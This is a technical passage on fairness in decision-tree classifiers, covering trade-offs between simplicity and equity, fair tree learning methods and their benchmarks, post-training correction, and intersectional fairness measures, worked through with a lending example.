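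The improved rule is also not a decision tree, because its second cell contains everyone who belongs to A or is weak, and no leaf can combine people in this way. A tree could test group membership and then strength within D, but it would put A in its own leaf, with a score of 0.66, ahead of D's weak applicants at 0.3. With 90 loans, D's share would be 33%. No tree built from these two tests improves on the single leaf at every admission rate. The improved rule is short enough to explain to an applicant, but it works only if the bank ignores some of what it knows. A bank interested only in efficiency would soon divide the second cell as well.

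In more complex cases, an improvement may be impossible to explain. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem also covers a wider class of rules, and they prove that every strict improvement on one rule in that class must treat people with identical records differently at random.

Another difficulty is that equity is not the same as statistical parity. The single leaf accepts both groups at the same rate, so its parity gap is zero, while the improved rule has a gap of 19 points in favour of D. If the bank had to keep the gap below 10 points, it could use only the simple rule. More equity does reduce the gap when the disadvantaged group is underrepresented, as B is in the worked tree, but only until the acceptance rates are equal. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a more complex model would beat an optimal tree under a parity limit.

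Leaf relabelling is also outside the model. The model requires every score to be a true average and the highest scores to be accepted first, but a relabelled tree may not follow that order. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that decision-makers could process the scores further, but study only the scores themselves.

### How much disadvantage the theorems need

Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend both theorems from yes-or-no features to any finite set of feature combinations. The disadvantage condition is harder to relax. It must hold for every pair of combinations, and real data with many features would rarely satisfy it exactly.

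A lower average for group D does not guarantee that a simple rule can be strictly improved. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's counterexample, average productivity is 0.182 in group A and 0.174 in group D, but D has the higher average both among people with a certain feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses within every subgroup. D has the lower average overall because fewer of its members have the feature. A rule that uses only this feature and group membership ranks D ahead of A at each value of the feature, and no other rule strictly improves on it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open what the weakest sufficient condition is.

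Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, does without the disadvantage condition for most results and measures fairness by errors:

unfairness = α · FN_D + β · FP_A + γ · FN_A + δ · FP_D, with γ ≤ α and δ ≤ β

FN stands for good applicants whom the rule rejects and FP for bad applicants whom it accepts, in the group shown. Mistakes that hurt D count at least as much as mistakes that hurt A. A perfectly accurate rule is also perfectly fair by this measure, but it isn't necessarily perfectly equitable. Agarwal proves that, for any simplification that ignores group membership, a more complex rule can strictly improve accuracy and fairness, and the same rule also improves equity. For the wider class of simplifications, accuracy and fairness still strictly improve and equity does not fall, but equity is guaranteed to rise only under the disadvantage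 condition.

This makes the result more general but also less specifically about inequity. If all four weights are equal, maximising fairness is the same as maximising accuracy, and it is no surprise that finer cells can improve accuracy. Without the disadvantage condition, the equity argument applies equally to either group. The bank in the example could give A's 60 strong applicants their own cell, which would raise both efficiency and A's share of the loans. For trees that ignore group membership, the theorem therefore shows only that a coarse leaf mixes strong applicants from both groups with weaker ones, and that a bank that separates out the strong applicants from only one group will favour that group. Disadvantage matters more in the second theorem, where it determines which group loses.

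Both versions also assume that the decision-maker knows the true averages. Agarwal explains in an earlier thesis, *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020), that this is deliberate, to keep sampling error out of the analysis, but a real bank can't ignore that error. The version of Adult with 17 yes-or-no features has 131,072 possible combinations but only 45,222 people, so most combinations contain nobody. A finer rule fitted to so little data may be worse on both measures.

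### The case for readable models

The best-known defence of simple models comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires complexity. When the data consist of meaningful features, complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones. The main example is a list of three rules for predicting rearrest within two years, which CORELS learned from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest for:

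- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The three-rule list has error rates similar to those of the COMPAS score, which uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, so matching it doesn't show that the list is as good as the best possible model. But Rudin also cites studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning methods did.

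Complex models can also be unfair. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. Two people with the same history may then get different bail decisions because of a typing error. A readable rule is also easier to challenge. Anyone can see that the first rule above treats men and women differently, and a defendant can object to it. The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it depends on race. ProPublica inferred that it did by fitting its own model to the scores, but Rudin thinks the inference was probably wrong.

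Interpretable models can also help researchers improve their data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Performance improved much more when the team interpreted the results, found mistakes in the data and processed it again. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

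Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a theoretical reason why simple models often do well. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models have almost the same error. Rudin argues that noise produces this effect. If chance events partly determine who repays, complex models generalise badly, so analysts have to use simpler ones, and a larger fraction of these perform about equally well. When there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. The argument applies to lending, which is noisy, but not to tasks with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin also notes that Breiman based his view of all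 trees on greedy ones, which are less accurate than optimised trees.

None of this contradicts the theorems, which establish that some improvement exists when the true averages are known. Rudin's evidence suggests that the gain in accuracy is often negligible when a model has to be learned from noisy data. But models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in fairness. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that the fairest models in an equally accurate set are vastly fairer than models chosen from it at random. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that such sets often include models that are both interpretable and fair. A bank still has to search for one, because choosing by accuracy alone would find it only by luck.

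Experiments have not produced a general rule about simplicity and fairness. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) describe a study that varied the number of features available to a classifier. The effect on fairness depended on how the sensitive attribute, the other features and the labels were correlated. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* examines Agarwal's result in experiments that also measure the loss of accuracy. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour objects to treating a formal trade-off as a direct conflict between the underlying values, as people often do after such results.

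As a compromise, a hybrid model uses a readable rule for some cases and a complex model for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) points out that this can create a new inequality, because one group may get readable decisions more often than another. Suppose the bank keeps the worked tree for L1 and L4 but uses a complex model for L2 and L3, where repayment is hardest to predict. Then 70% of group A would get a decision that a loan officer can explain, but only 50% of group B would.

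## Do local adjustments add up to a fair tree?

Split-level rules and leaf relabelling adjust one part of the tree at a time, but the parity gap depends on the whole tree. Local adjustments reliably add up to a fair tree only if every split is almost exactly neutral between the groups. Requiring neutral splits rules out many trees that are fair as a whole, while allowing small differences at each split can lead to a large gap.

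### Fair trees with unfair splits

Quintanilla and Van Horebeek proved that parity at every split guarantees parity of the tree, but a tree can also reach parity without it. Once the bank flips L3 in the worked tree, the accepting leaves contribute +20, +10 and −30 points to the gap, which add up to zero. The tree then accepts 70% of each group, although its root sends 60% of group A and only 30% of group B to the left. A rule requiring parity at every split would exclude this root. If no other feature qualified, the tree would be a single leaf with 50% accuracy, compared with 68% for the relabelled tree.

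The local condition is so strict because it is equivalent to parity under every possible labelling of the leaves, which is more than the bank asked for. The proof is short, though it is not in their article. If every labelling has parity, so does the one that accepts only a single leaf, so equal shares of both groups reach that leaf. This holds for each leaf, so equal shares also reach every node above the leaves, and every split must be neutral. Only four of the worked tree's 16 possible labellings have no gap, and two of those give everyone the same answer.

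The stricter guarantee has some value. If the bank later raises its standards and rejects L3 again, the 30-point gap returns, which could not happen with neutral splits.

Cancellation can also hide unequal treatment within a branch. Suppose the root tests income and sends low-income applicants to the right. The relabelled tree accepts everyone on the left, but on the right it accepts 57% of group B and 25% of group A, so a low-income member of A is less than half as likely to get a loan as a low-income member of B. Jo and colleagues let users of FairOCT rule this out with conditional statistical parity, which requires equal acceptance rates among people who share a legitimate feature, such as the number of prior offences in their COMPAS experiments. If income counts as legitimate, the original tree meets this criterion despite its 30-point overall gap, because it accepts everyone on the left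 and rejects everyone on the right. The relabelled tree has no overall gap but fails the criterion by 32 points. Whether cancellation is acceptable therefore depends on whether the bank owes parity only to the groups as a whole or also to people with similar incomes.

### How small differences accumulate

Real features are rarely independent of group membership, so a practical rule has to allow some difference at each split. Suppose that, at every split, the share of group A's arrivals that goes left differs from the share of group B's by at most e. For a tree of depth d, the parity gap is then at most

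1 − (1 − e)^d

This bound is a new calculation that extends the published theorem, which covers only e = 0. It follows from matching members of the two groups.

1. At the root, match equal shares of A and B within each branch. In the worked tree, this matches 30% of each group on the left and 40% on the right, or 70% in all. In general, the matched share is 1 minus the difference between the branching rates, so it is at least 1 − e.
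2. Choose the matched people at random, so that on average they branch like the rest of their group at that node. At the next split, at least a fraction 1 − e of them can again find a match in the same branch.
3. After d splits, at least (1 − e)^d of each group is in a leaf with a matching share of the other group.
4. Everyone in a leaf gets the same answer, so matched people add equally to both acceptance rates. Only the unmatched remainder, at most 1 − (1 − e)^d, can create a gap.

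The table gives the largest possible gap in percentage points.

| Difference allowed at each split | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 points | 9.8 | 18.5 | 33.7 |
| 10 points | 19.0 | 34.4 | 57.0 |
| 20 points | 36.0 | 59.0 | 83.2 |

No smaller bound holds for all trees, because the chain of four nearly neutral tests that accepts 18.5% of group A and none of group B reaches this one exactly. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points at depth 4, the learner would have to keep the difference at each split below about 1.3 points. It could seldom check whether it had done so. If 100 members of each group reach a node and half of them go left, the difference in branching rates has a standard error of about 7 points.

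Limits on information gain about group membership are looser than they seem. When the groups are equally large, a test that sends 56% of A and 44% of B to the left provides only about 0.01 bits of information about group membership. But the two rates differ by 12 points, and four levels of such tests could produce a gap of 40 points.

These are worst cases, in which every difference favours the same group and the leaves are labelled to make the gap as large as possible. In the worked tree, the branching rates differ by up to 32 points, so the bound is 54 points, but no labelling of its leaves produces a gap above 30. Still, the bound grows with depth, and greedy learners tend to build deep trees. Van der Linden and colleagues review a comparison by Murthy and Salzberg in which greedy trees had, on average, about twice the maximum depth of the true trees that generated the data. If a greedy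 tree has depth 8 where depth 4 would be enough, the bound for 5-point differences rises from 18.5 to 33.7 points.

### Why a branch cannot be judged alone

On the right side of the worked tree, rejecting everyone causes 32 errors and adds nothing to the gap, while accepting L3 causes 42 errors and shifts the gap by 30 points towards group B. A learner that evaluates only this branch will reject everyone, because that is better on both counts. But the most accurate labelling without a gap accepts L3, because its shift cancels the left side's 30-point gap in favour of group A. If the left side accepted only L1, accepting L3 would leave a gap of 10 points in favour of B, and if the left side accepted nobody, the gap would be 30 points.

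A learner also cannot simply prefer the branch with the smaller imbalance when two candidates favour the same group. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that which candidate makes the tree fairer still depends on the rest of the tree. If the left side has an imbalance of +30 points, a right side at −30 gives a fairer tree than one at −10.

This causes problems for two standard methods. A greedy learner settles each node without accounting for what the other branches will contribute. Ordinary dynamic programming keeps only the best solution for each set of applicants, so before combining the two sides it would discard the version that accepts L3. DPF avoids this by keeping several candidates, with bounds on what the rest of the tree can still contribute. Requiring parity within every subtree would not make the subtrees independent either. Van der Linden and colleagues give this as an example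 of a constraint their framework cannot handle, although it can handle parity for the whole tree.

When accuracy is the only goal, the most important choices are near the root. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) reports an experiment that generated all the nearly optimal trees for various settings and measured the proportion of splits at each level that had the highest information gain. The proportion generally rose towards the leaves, so a learner can be greedy there and lose little accuracy. A fairness limit may change this. In the worked tree, when no gap is allowed, a greedy choice at the lowest level, the lower right test, lowers accuracy by two points.

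### Backtracking and separate trees

If early splits cause trouble later, a learner could go back and change them. Stempel, Cerrato and Kramer (2025), in *Exploring the Design Space of Fair Tree Learning Algorithms*, tested this idea along with three others. Each method has a parameter γ that controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness:

- **Combined criterion:** the learner uses GroupCART's splitting score, with γ as the weight.
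- **Constrained criterion:** the learner follows FFTree's rule, with γ as the limit on a split's gain in the sensitive attribute, and creates a leaf if no split qualifies.
- **Backtracking:** the learner applies the same limit, but if it finds no acceptable split in a branch, it returns to the node above and tries the next-best test there.
- **Two trees:** one tree uses only the gain in the label. The other always picks the test that reveals least about the group, but its leaves still predict the label. The final score is (1 − γ) times the first tree's score plus γ times the second's.

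The experiments used Adult, COMPAS and a Dutch census dataset, each randomly split 15 times into two-thirds training data and one-third test data. Each method was tested at 50 values of γ and scored by the area under the curve of AUC for the label plotted against 1 minus the parity gap. The AUC axis runs from 0.5 to 1, so the largest possible area is 0.5. The baseline was an ordinary tree with a separate threshold for each group.

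| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined criterion | 0.451 | 0.402 | 0.464 |
| Constrained criterion | 0.448 | 0.400 | 0.459 |
| Backtracking | 0.220 | 0.430 | 0.455 |
| Two trees | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.463 |
| Baseline: separate thresholds | 0.339 | 0.406 | 0.419 |

Backtracking was significantly better than the other three methods on COMPAS. On Adult, its average was less than half that of the combined criterion, with a standard deviation of 0.207. This spread is consistent with scores of about 0.43 in half of the runs and close to zero in the rest. Backtracking was also by far the slowest method. With a limit of ten hours per dataset, Stempel and colleagues could test only five of the twelve tree sizes on Adult and eight on COMPAS.

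Backtracking might fail because it can discard a split that meets the limit when a later split does not. Suppose the limit is 0.07 bits. The root of the worked tree passes with 0.067 bits, but the lower right split exceeds the limit with 0.072. The constrained method turns the right side into a leaf and keeps the root. Backtracking treats the missing split as a failure and discards the root, although a leaf on the right would do no harm. If no other root works, it returns an empty tree. This may happen often on Adult, where many features are related to sex.

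Neither response addresses the problem. The constrained tree still has a 30-point gap because the root passes the limit. Backtracking revisits a split only when some test reveals too much about the group. It never calculates the tree's parity gap, so it can't accept the lower right split to offset the root. Stempel and colleagues acknowledge that their method still works node by node and may miss the best tree overall.

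The areas are also hard to interpret because the formula extends each curve to the right edge at the level of its least fair point. A method that only returned a constant prediction would have an AUC of 0.5 and no gap, so its curve would be a flat line with the maximum area of 0.5. If it also found a useful tree with an AUC of 0.7 and a gap of 20 points, its area would fall to 0.42. The success of backtracking on COMPAS may therefore mean only that it avoided very unfair trees. Its 50 settings produced about five distinct results there, which lay closer together than those of any other method. However, the plotted curves suggest that backtracking offers some intermediate trade-offs that the constrained method does not.

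The two-tree method produced the most distinct results on Adult, about 24 compared with 11 for the combined criterion. It is also the fastest, since changing γ doesn't require new trees. But the measure may make the method look better than it is. If the second tree gave everyone nearly the same score, about 0.25 on Adult, mixing it in would pull high scores down, and the gap would shrink because fewer people passed a cut-off of 0.5. The AUC would hardly change, because it depends only on how the scores rank people.

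### Local methods against optimal trees of the same depth

A more direct test compares local methods with optimal fair trees under the same limits on depth and gap. *Supplementary Material for Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2022) compares DPF with the 2010 method, which is run with the additive splitting score and relabelling. All trees had a maximum depth of 3 and a training gap of at most 5 points. The table shows averages over random test sets, next to the accuracy of always predicting the dataset's most common outcome.

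| Dataset | Most common outcome | DPF: accuracy | DPF: gap | 2010 method: accuracy | 2010 method: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.2% | 80.4% | 5.1 | 78.0% | 1.9 |
| Bank marketing | 88.3% | 89.7% | 1.7 | 89.0% | 0.5 |
| Communities and Crime | 93.9% | 94.6% | 3.2 | 93.9% | 1.3 |
| COMPAS, any offence | 54.5% | 59.1% | 4.6 | 55.6% | 1.1 |
| COMPAS, violent offences | 83.8% | 83.7% | 0.3 | 83.8% | 0.3 |
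| Dutch census | 52.4% | 77.4% | 5.0 | 68.2% | 0.6 |
| German Credit | 70.0% | 70.3% | 2.1 | 70.3% | 0.9 |
| KDD census income | 93.9% | 94.3% | 1.0 | 93.9% | 0.0 |
| OULAD (online students) | 68.0% | 68.7% | 2.1 | 68.0% | 0.1 |
| Ricci (firefighters) | 52.5% | 66.0% | 13.4 | 53.3% | 0.0 |
| Students, mathematics | 67.1% | 85.5% | 2.8 | 73.9% | 2.5 |
| Students, Portuguese | 84.6% | 90.5% | 0.8 | 89.4% | 2.3 |

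Van der Linden and colleagues also tested ordinary trees trained on relabelled records. On seven datasets, DPF was significantly more accurate than any rival that stayed within the limit on average. Three datasets had no significant winner, and the 2010 method came first on Ricci and Adult. It won on Adult only because DPF, which was 2.4 points more accurate, was disqualified for exceeding the limit by 0.1 points.

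The accuracy differences overstate the advantage of whole-tree search, because the 2010 method produced smaller gaps than DPF on most datasets. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so flipping one can move the gap far past the target, whereas DPF uses nearly all of the permitted gap if that improves accuracy. Part of the 2010 method's accuracy loss therefore came from reducing the gap more than required. On several datasets its trees were no more accurate than a constant prediction, but some of these leave little room for improvement, and DPF barely did better. Both methods often exceeded the limit on test data, especially on small datasets. The averages partly hide this, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. DPF's gap for the mathematics students, for example, had a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

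Jo and colleagues compared FairOCT with three versions of the 2010 method at depths 2 and 3, using the same two groups and the same definition of the gap for both. For a given limit, FairOCT's accuracy on test data was higher by an average of:

- 1.6 points when the 2010 method used ordinary splits before relabelling
- 1.7 points when it used the subtractive score
- 2.8 points when it used the additive score

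FairOCT did best in every experiment, even though many of its searches did not finish. Of the other three methods, the one using the additive score, which van der Linden and his co-authors chose for their comparison, did worst. Fairness-aware splits seem to bring no benefit in trees this small when relabelling follows.

These results don't show how much accuracy is lost by treating fairness locally, because the 2010 method also grows its trees greedily. Even without a fairness constraint, optimal trees are 1 to 5% more accurate on new data than greedy trees of similar size, according to earlier studies that van der Linden and colleagues cite. Jo's differences fall within that range. A cleaner experiment, which neither comparison includes, would find the most accurate tree of a given depth, relabel its leaves, and compare it with the best fair tree of the same depth.

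### What correction after training cannot recover

A theoretical result in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) isolates the effect of correcting for fairness only after training. The paper studies the correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalised odds. This correction uses only the model's prediction or score and the person's group, so it can't use any other feature that the model ignored.

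They constructed an example in which this is disastrous. With one choice of numbers, half of all applicants repay, and group membership matches repayment in 95% of cases. Another feature, such as having a stable job, matches repayment in 90%. Among applicants with the same repayment outcome, having a stable job and group membership are unrelated.

1. The most accurate model predicts from group membership alone and is wrong 5% of the time.
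2. Its predictions reveal nothing except the group. To satisfy equalised odds, the correction must therefore give everyone the same chance of a loan, and the error rate rises to 50%.
3. A model that predicts from the job alone satisfies equalised odds and is wrong only 10% of the time.

Hardt and his co-authors showed that their correction is optimal if it starts from the best possible score based on all the features. Woodworth and colleagues reply that, in general, nobody can learn such a score from finite data. They also prove that the guarantee can fail if the model comes from a restricted class, such as linear models that use few features.

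Small trees are a restricted class too. In the example, a tree with one split would test group membership, and no correction could recover the information about jobs. A tree of depth 2 could test both features, but the second test changes no majority label, so pruning would remove it. If the bank keeps that test, relabelling two of the four leaves gives the predictions of the job-only model, which has a 10% error rate. A correction that uses only the tree's original decisions would still fail. Woodworth's result therefore applies to a tree when its leaves, or the scores passed to the correction, no longer separate people whom a fair model would treat differently.

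The example is extreme, and it lets the model use group membership, which a lender's tree usually may not do, but a close proxy would have the same effect. The numbers also depend on using equalised odds as the fairness criterion. The job-only model would accept 86% of one group and 14% of the other, so it would be useless for statistical parity. But the worked tree has the same weakness under parity, because once the bank prunes it to its root, relabelling can no longer close the gap without giving everyone the same answer.

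Stempel and colleagues expected none of their trees to beat the baseline with separate thresholds, because that adjustment is optimal. But it is optimal only for the tree it starts from, so a tree grown with fairness in mind could do better.

Woodworth and his co-authors still recommend correction, but only after training with an approximate fairness constraint. They use half of the data for training and the other half to correct the remaining difference. A bank would limit the difference while searching for a tree, then adjust the decisions using data on applicants left out of the search. The adjustment can be small because the search has already chosen splits that allow a fair labelling with few changes.

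## Does fairness for single groups extend to intersecting groups?

Once the bank has flipped L3, the worked tree accepts 70% of group A and 70% of group B. Suppose that A and B are racial groups and that each consists of 50 men and 50 women, who reach the leaves in these numbers:

| Leaf | A men | A women | B men | B women | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 15 | accept |
| L2 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 5 | accept |
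| L3 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 25 | accept (flipped) |
| L4 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 | reject |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% | |

The tree accepts 70 of the 100 men and 70 of the 100 women. Someone who audited race and sex separately would therefore find no gap, even though A men and B women are almost twice as likely to get a loan as A women and B men. These four groups are intersectional, meaning that each is defined by a combination of two or more sensitive attributes.

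In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a classifier accepts all black men, all white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. They found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods often equalised the treatment of single groups but still left large differences between intersectional ones.

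### People who share a leaf

Flipping L3 helped the intersectional groups somewhat. The original tree accepted 78% of A men, 42% of A women, 20% of B men and 40% of B women, so the largest gap was 58 points, and it is now 40. Of the 16 possible labellings, only the two that give everyone the same answer close the gap completely. The smallest gap among the other 14 is 18 points, which the bank gets by accepting only L2 or by rejecting only L2. The first is 53% accurate and the second 47%, so neither is much use.

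Relabelling cannot separate people who share a leaf. To help A women and B men, the bank would have to accept everyone in L4, which contains half of each of those groups but also the last few A men and B women. If the bank instead accepted a random share of each leaf, then with these counts the four acceptance rates would be equal only if the share were the same in every leaf, and the tree would then have no effect on who is accepted. Alternatively, the bank could add a test that picks out 20 A women and 20 B men from L4 and accept those 40 people, which would bring all four groups' acceptance rates to 90%. If 20% of them repay, as in the rest of L4, accuracy would fall from 68% to 56%. The new test would also come close to selecting people by race and sex in combination.

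A splitting score that accounts for race and sex separately can miss unequal treatment of groups defined by both. For example, a test might send A men and B women to the left and everyone else to the right. Each branch is half A and half B, and half men and half women, so the test's information gain is zero for race and zero for sex. A learner that subtracts both gains from the score would therefore not penalize the test. Treating the combination of race and sex as a single attribute with four values fixes this, because the same test then has a gain of 1 bit. Likewise, the theorem that neutral splits produce a fair tree covers intersectional groups only if every split is neutral between all of them.

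### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues wanted a definition that covers a large collection of groups, which they call G. A classifier satisfies statistical parity subgroup fairness with limit γ if every group g in the collection meets the condition

P(g) · |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

The first factor, P(g), is the group's share of the population, so a given difference counts for less in a smaller group. The second is the difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. In the relabelled tree, each intersectional group makes up a quarter of the applicants and differs from the overall rate by 20 points, which gives 0.25 · 0.20 = 0.05. The highest value in the original tree was about 0.08, for A men. A second version of the definition compares false positive rates instead, and P(g) is then the share of the population that belongs to the group and has an unfavourable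 true outcome.

The collection G cannot contain every possible group. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong, but nobody could have named that group in advance. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict G to groups with a simple description in terms of the sensitive attributes, such as conjunctions ("black and female") or linear groups, which contain everyone for whom a weighted sum of the attributes exceeds a threshold. With such restrictions, a reasonably large sample is enough to estimate the unfairness of all the groups at once.

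Finding the worst-treated group can still take too long, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a known learning problem. Suppose a tree accepts half of all applicants, and a rule that uses only race, sex and age predicts its decisions better than chance. Then the tree must accept the people the rule picks out at a different rate from the average. Auditing is therefore as hard as finding such a rule, and no known algorithm does that efficiently in the worst case, even for conjunctions. On real data, however, standard learning methods often find good rules, so auditors can use them.

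The newest results concern linear groups. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows how an auditor with a good learning algorithm could find the worst-treated group by solving a series of learning problems. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that this condition is hard to meet. Even when the attributes follow a normal distribution and the threshold is zero, which should make the search easier, no efficient algorithm can be sure of coming close to the worst-treated group unless a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard turns out to be easy. This difficulty matters little to a bank that records only race and sex, because it has just four single groups and four intersections to check. To check a tree, the bank needs only the number of people from each group in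 each leaf.

To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, a Learner and an Auditor:

1. The Learner trains a classifier that makes few errors, counting a penalty for unfairness to the groups found so far.
2. The Auditor looks for the group that the Learner's classifiers, taken together, treat most unfairly.
3. The penalty for that group goes up, and the Learner trains another classifier.

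One version of the game provably comes close to the best solution in a reasonable number of rounds. A simpler and faster version is guaranteed to do so only in the limit, but it worked well on the Communities and Crime data, where it approximately equalised false positive rates over all linear groups based on 18 attributes. Both versions produce a random mixture of classifiers, so a bank using trees would have to draw one at random for each applicant.

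### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to the size weighting because it gives the least protection to small minorities. Their alternative extends the 80% rule, a US guideline that treats it as evidence of discrimination if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of another's. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every pair of intersectional groups sᵢ and sⱼ and for both outcomes y,

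e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | sᵢ) / P(Ŷ = y | sⱼ) ≤ e^ε

A ratio of 80% corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. In the relabelled tree, the highest acceptance rate is 1.8 times the lowest, but the definition also covers rejections, and the highest rejection rate (50%) is 5 times the lowest (10%). The tree therefore has an ε of ln 5, about 1.61.

The original tree had an ε of only 1.36, because its most extreme ratio was 3.9, between the acceptance rates of A men and B men. So flipping L3 made the tree fairer by the largest gap and by subgroup fairness, but less fair by differential fairness. The measures disagree because hardly any A men or B women are now rejected, which makes the rejection rate of the other two groups high by comparison. The 80% rule covers only favourable outcomes, and the tree improved by that standard because the lowest acceptance rate rose from 26% of the highest to 56%.

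Differential fairness for the intersections guarantees at least the same level of fairness for each attribute alone. This is because the acceptance rate for men, for example, is an average of the rates for men in group A and men in group B, so it lies between them. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with university admissions in which one gender has the higher admission rate within each of two races but the lower rate overall. In their example, ε is 1.51 for the four intersections, 0.87 for race and 0.23 for gender. Subgroup fairness offers no such guarantee, since two small deviations in the same direction can add up to a larger one when the groups merge. An auditor therefore has to list the single groups and partial combinations as well, which with ten yes-or-no attributes means 59,048 groups instead of 1,024.

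Foulds and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for each kind of unfairness. The table shows the results when they set the target for unfairness to zero. The ratio, e^ε, is the largest between any two intersectional groups.

| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy | ε | Ratio | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 83.9% | 2.12 | 8.3 | 0.040 |
| Adult | subgroup fairness | 83.5% | 1.84 | 6.3 | 0.017 |
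| Adult | differential fairness | 81.1% | 1.60 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS | none | 70.0% | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS | subgroup fairness | 69.0% | 0.83 | 2.3 | 0.017 |
| COMPAS | differential fairness | 68.6% | 0.21 | 1.2 | 0.015 |

The penalty for differential fairness did better on both measures but lowered accuracy somewhat more. On COMPAS, it brought the ratio within the 80% rule. On Adult, though, some groups were still five times as likely as others to get one of the two predictions, so a penalty with a target of zero may still leave unfairness far above zero.

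### When single-group fairness is enough

It would be convenient if a bank could check each attribute separately and infer the rest. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, worked out when this is possible. Write u* for the smallest ε that holds for the intersectional groups, and u₁ to u_d for the smallest ε for each of the d attributes alone. Then

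u* ≤ u₁ + u₂ + … + u_d

if the attributes are independent of each other in the whole population and also among people with the same prediction.

The tree in the worked example meets the first condition but not the second. Half of each race is male, so race and sex are unrelated among all applicants. But among the 140 people the tree accepts, 64% of group A are men, compared with 36% of group B. Neither attribute has a gap of its own, so the sum on the right is zero, but u* is 1.61. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet both conditions.

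For other cases they prove a weaker bound. Pick a decision at random, and then pick two people who received that decision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the ratio between their groups' rates is at most

u₁ + u₂ + … + u_d + 2√2 · s\*/√δ

where s\* measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two conditions. For the relabelled tree, s\* is about 0.41. With δ = 10%, the bound is 3.7, which allows a ratio of about 40 when the true maximum is 5. The bounds were loose in their own experiments too, which used a random forest and census data on 2.5 million people. The first part of the formula turned out to be more useful: it was reasonably close to u* on average, even without the conditions. As a rough estimate for many attributes it may be acceptable, but it fails completely in a case like the worked tree.

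### Correcting leaf values for many groups

Trees that predict a number offer more room for adjustment than trees that predict yes or no. Fitzsimons, Osborne and Roberts (2018), in *Intersectionality*, correct the leaves of a finished regression tree so that the average prediction is the same for any list of groups. If y is the list of leaf values, the new value of leaf j is

yⱼ − zⱼ(zᵀz)⁻¹zᵀy

Here z is a table with a row for each leaf and a column for each pair of groups that should have equal averages. Each entry is the leaf's partial imbalance between the two groups. The formula equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the leaf values, measured by the sum of squared changes.

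One test of the correction used the salaries of Illinois state employees. The uncorrected model predicted an average of $41,890 for female veterans and $52,777 for men who were not veterans, with the other two groups in between. After the correction, all four averages were within two dollars of $48,694. The typical prediction error rose from $12,086 to $12,772, or about 6%.

Suppose the bank uses the worked tree to predict each applicant's chance of repayment. The leaf values are 0.83, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and the average prediction is 0.55 for group A and 0.45 for group B. Equalising the averages of the two races changes the leaf values to 0.68, 0.52, 0.63 and 0.20, and both averages become 0.50. But the bank needs a cut-off to decide who gets a loan, and equal averages do not imply equal acceptance rates. A cut-off of 0.5 happens to accept 70% of each group, while a cut-off of 0.65 accepts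 only L1, which contains 40% of group A and 20% of group B. The formula can't produce yes-or-no labels directly, because it relies on moving each leaf by a small amount, and a label can only stay as it is or flip.

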